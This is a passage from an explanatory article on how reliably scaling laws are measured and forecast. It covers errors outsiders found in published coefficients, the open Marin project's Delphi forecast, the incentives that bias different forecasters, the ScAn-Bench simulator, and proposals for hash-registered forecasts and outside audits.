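OpenAI and DeepMind had the compute, skilled staff and access to their own recipes, but both published wrong coefficients. Outsiders found both errors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, found one of them without any training runs. The experiment in which Porian and colleagues brought the exponent back to 0.5 used less compute than a single run at DeepMind's largest IsoFLOP budget. Two researchers explained part of the gap with algebra. One was at MIT, though the other was at Microsoft Research.

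Small teams can also run large training jobs. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that during training of the 32-billion-parameter model, "most days there was just one person keeping the run moving". The Marin team's later Delphi forecast was more accurate than most published ones. So a good forecast at 10^23 FLOP doesn't require a large staff or a company's secrets.

Finding an error in someone else's scaling law is easier than measuring a new one, so these successes don't show that outsiders can replace the large developers. A single inconsistency is enough to reveal an error, and the published result shows where to look. Porian and colleagues knew that a successful correction should give a value near 0.5, and the two papers they examined were unusually informative. An error in a law that a company uses privately may never be found unless the company notices that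 a large model has missed its forecast.

Marin is independent in its methods, but it depended on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to train the 32-billion-parameter model. Marin reports changing the batch size during that run to divide it evenly among three groups of chips, then changing it back after a move to different ones. A company with its own cluster has fewer interruptions of this kind.

For models up to around a billion parameters, a university group with good tuning can measure scaling laws as reliably as anyone. Few groups can check forecasts at 10^23 FLOP, but the number is growing. Near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, reliable measurement is essentially limited to a few organisations, because the only way to check a forecast is to train a frontier model.

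### What different forecasters know, and what might bias them

A company predicting its own next model knows the recipe, the data and every earlier failure. It also has a strong reason to get the internal forecast right, since a mistake could waste a large part of its budget. Other incentives affect its public statements. Investors and customers like to hear that more compute will bring large improvements, but a cautious forecast is easier to beat, and competitors can learn something about the recipe from a precise one. The company may therefore keep an excellent forecast private and publish only a chart of it after the run has succeeded.

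Very different curves can fit the same small runs almost equally well, so a team that prefers a high or low forecast can usually, without being dishonest, find a defensible fit that produces it.

Even a company's own forecast can have less evidence behind it than it seems to. Microsoft AI tests most architecture changes at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but says its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000. A grid of runs at a fixed tokens-per-parameter ratio can't separate the effect of model size from that of data. This matters little when comparing two designs at that ratio, but it makes a forecast for a much higher ratio less certain.

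An open project knows just as much about its own recipe, and others can check its work. It still has incentives to make its forecasts look good, though milder ones, because it depends on partners for hardware and volunteers for part of the work, and a successful public forecast is good publicity. It might choose runs that are easy to predict, or present a forecast that was too pessimistic as a success. For example, a summary published with Liang's post describes Marin's mixture-of-experts model as beating its forecast.

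Outsiders predicting a closed model's performance have the least information, only the benchmark scores of earlier models and perhaps an estimate of the new model's training compute. Zhang and colleagues' curves can turn that estimate into a likely best score, but they can't correct errors in it. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the predicted reducible loss will be off by about 20%, using the exponent from Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data. That is ten times Delphi's error, even if the rest of the forecast is perfect. Outside forecasters may also gain attention from dramatic predictions, and vague predictions are hard to prove wrong.

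Some companies publish enough to calculate a model's compute. According to Microsoft AI, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training it took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.9 million H100-hours, not counting reinforcement learning or earlier experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may not have published comparable numbers for any of their 2026 flagship models. Outsiders mostly have to rely on estimates for those models.

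### Releasing runs, registering forecasts and outside audits

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish a table with the size, training tokens, compute and final loss of every run, including the ones they dropped. For a study like Chinchilla, the table would have a few hundred rows, and publishing it would have saved Epoch AI the work of recovering the data from a figure.

Marin goes further with Delphi, releasing the data behind every figure in its report and linking each row to the log of its training run. It has also released model checkpoints, including some from partway through training, and pipelines that rebuild the training data from public sources. Critics can change the fit, retrain a small model whose result looks wrong, or test the recipe on other data. A commercial developer that released this much would give away its recipe. Publishing only a table of losses would reveal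 less, but would still show competitors how well the recipe scales.

Marin also shares its work during training. In its introduction to the project, the team promises to publish "the code, the data, the experiments, the mistakes...all in real-time", and it logs each experiment as a public issue on GitHub. During the 32-billion-parameter run, outsiders could see the loss spikes and comment on them, "with some folks telling us we were doomed", while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. This openness makes failures harder to forget, but it only helps if people with enough knowledge take the time to look.

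Researchers without many chips can test scaling-law methods with *ScAn-Bench*, which replaces training with a predictor fitted to 4,524 checkpoints from language-model runs. The user chooses a model size, training length and settings, and the predictor estimates the loss. A hundred estimates take 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. *ScAn-Bench* tested several methods by giving them simulated runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and asking for predictions at 20 times that compute.

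No combination of methods for choosing runs and extrapolating from them was best for both language models and models of images and text. An adaptive search called CARBS predicted the best model size poorly because it concentrated its runs in a narrow region. It might still look like the obvious choice to a team that wants a good model, because it quickly found settings with low losses.

The predictor isn't accurate enough to check individual forecasts. Its typical error for language models was 0.27 on runs it hadn't seen. If that is in nats, it is over ten times the variation between seeds that Kaplan and colleagues reported, and nearly 70 times Delphi's error. Badly chosen settings probably account for much of the error. The benchmark can help researchers discard poor methods, but the remaining methods still need testing on real models.

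Registered forecasts help with a different problem, the habit of publishing only successes. Liang says Marin uses them because it wants to know that a model will "be good before we even start training". A closed company could register a forecast without revealing it until after the run. It would write the predicted loss, the planned compute and the test data in a document, add a long random string and publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the whole text. Once it released the document, anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the forecast hadn't changed.

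However, a company could publish ten hashes and open only the one that turned out well. It could also misreport the final loss. Solving both problems requires an outside auditor who sees every sealed forecast, has access to the training logs and measures the loss on text that the company hasn't seen. The auditor could then report how many forecasts the company made and how large the errors were, without revealing the model's size or recipe.

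No developer seems to have submitted a scaling forecast to an audit like this. It would cost very little compared with the training run, because the auditor wouldn't have to train anything large. Arranging access would be harder, because the auditor would learn commercially valuable details. The auditor would also need enough experience to notice a mistuned small run or an unreported failure, and many of the people with that experience work for the companies they would be auditing.
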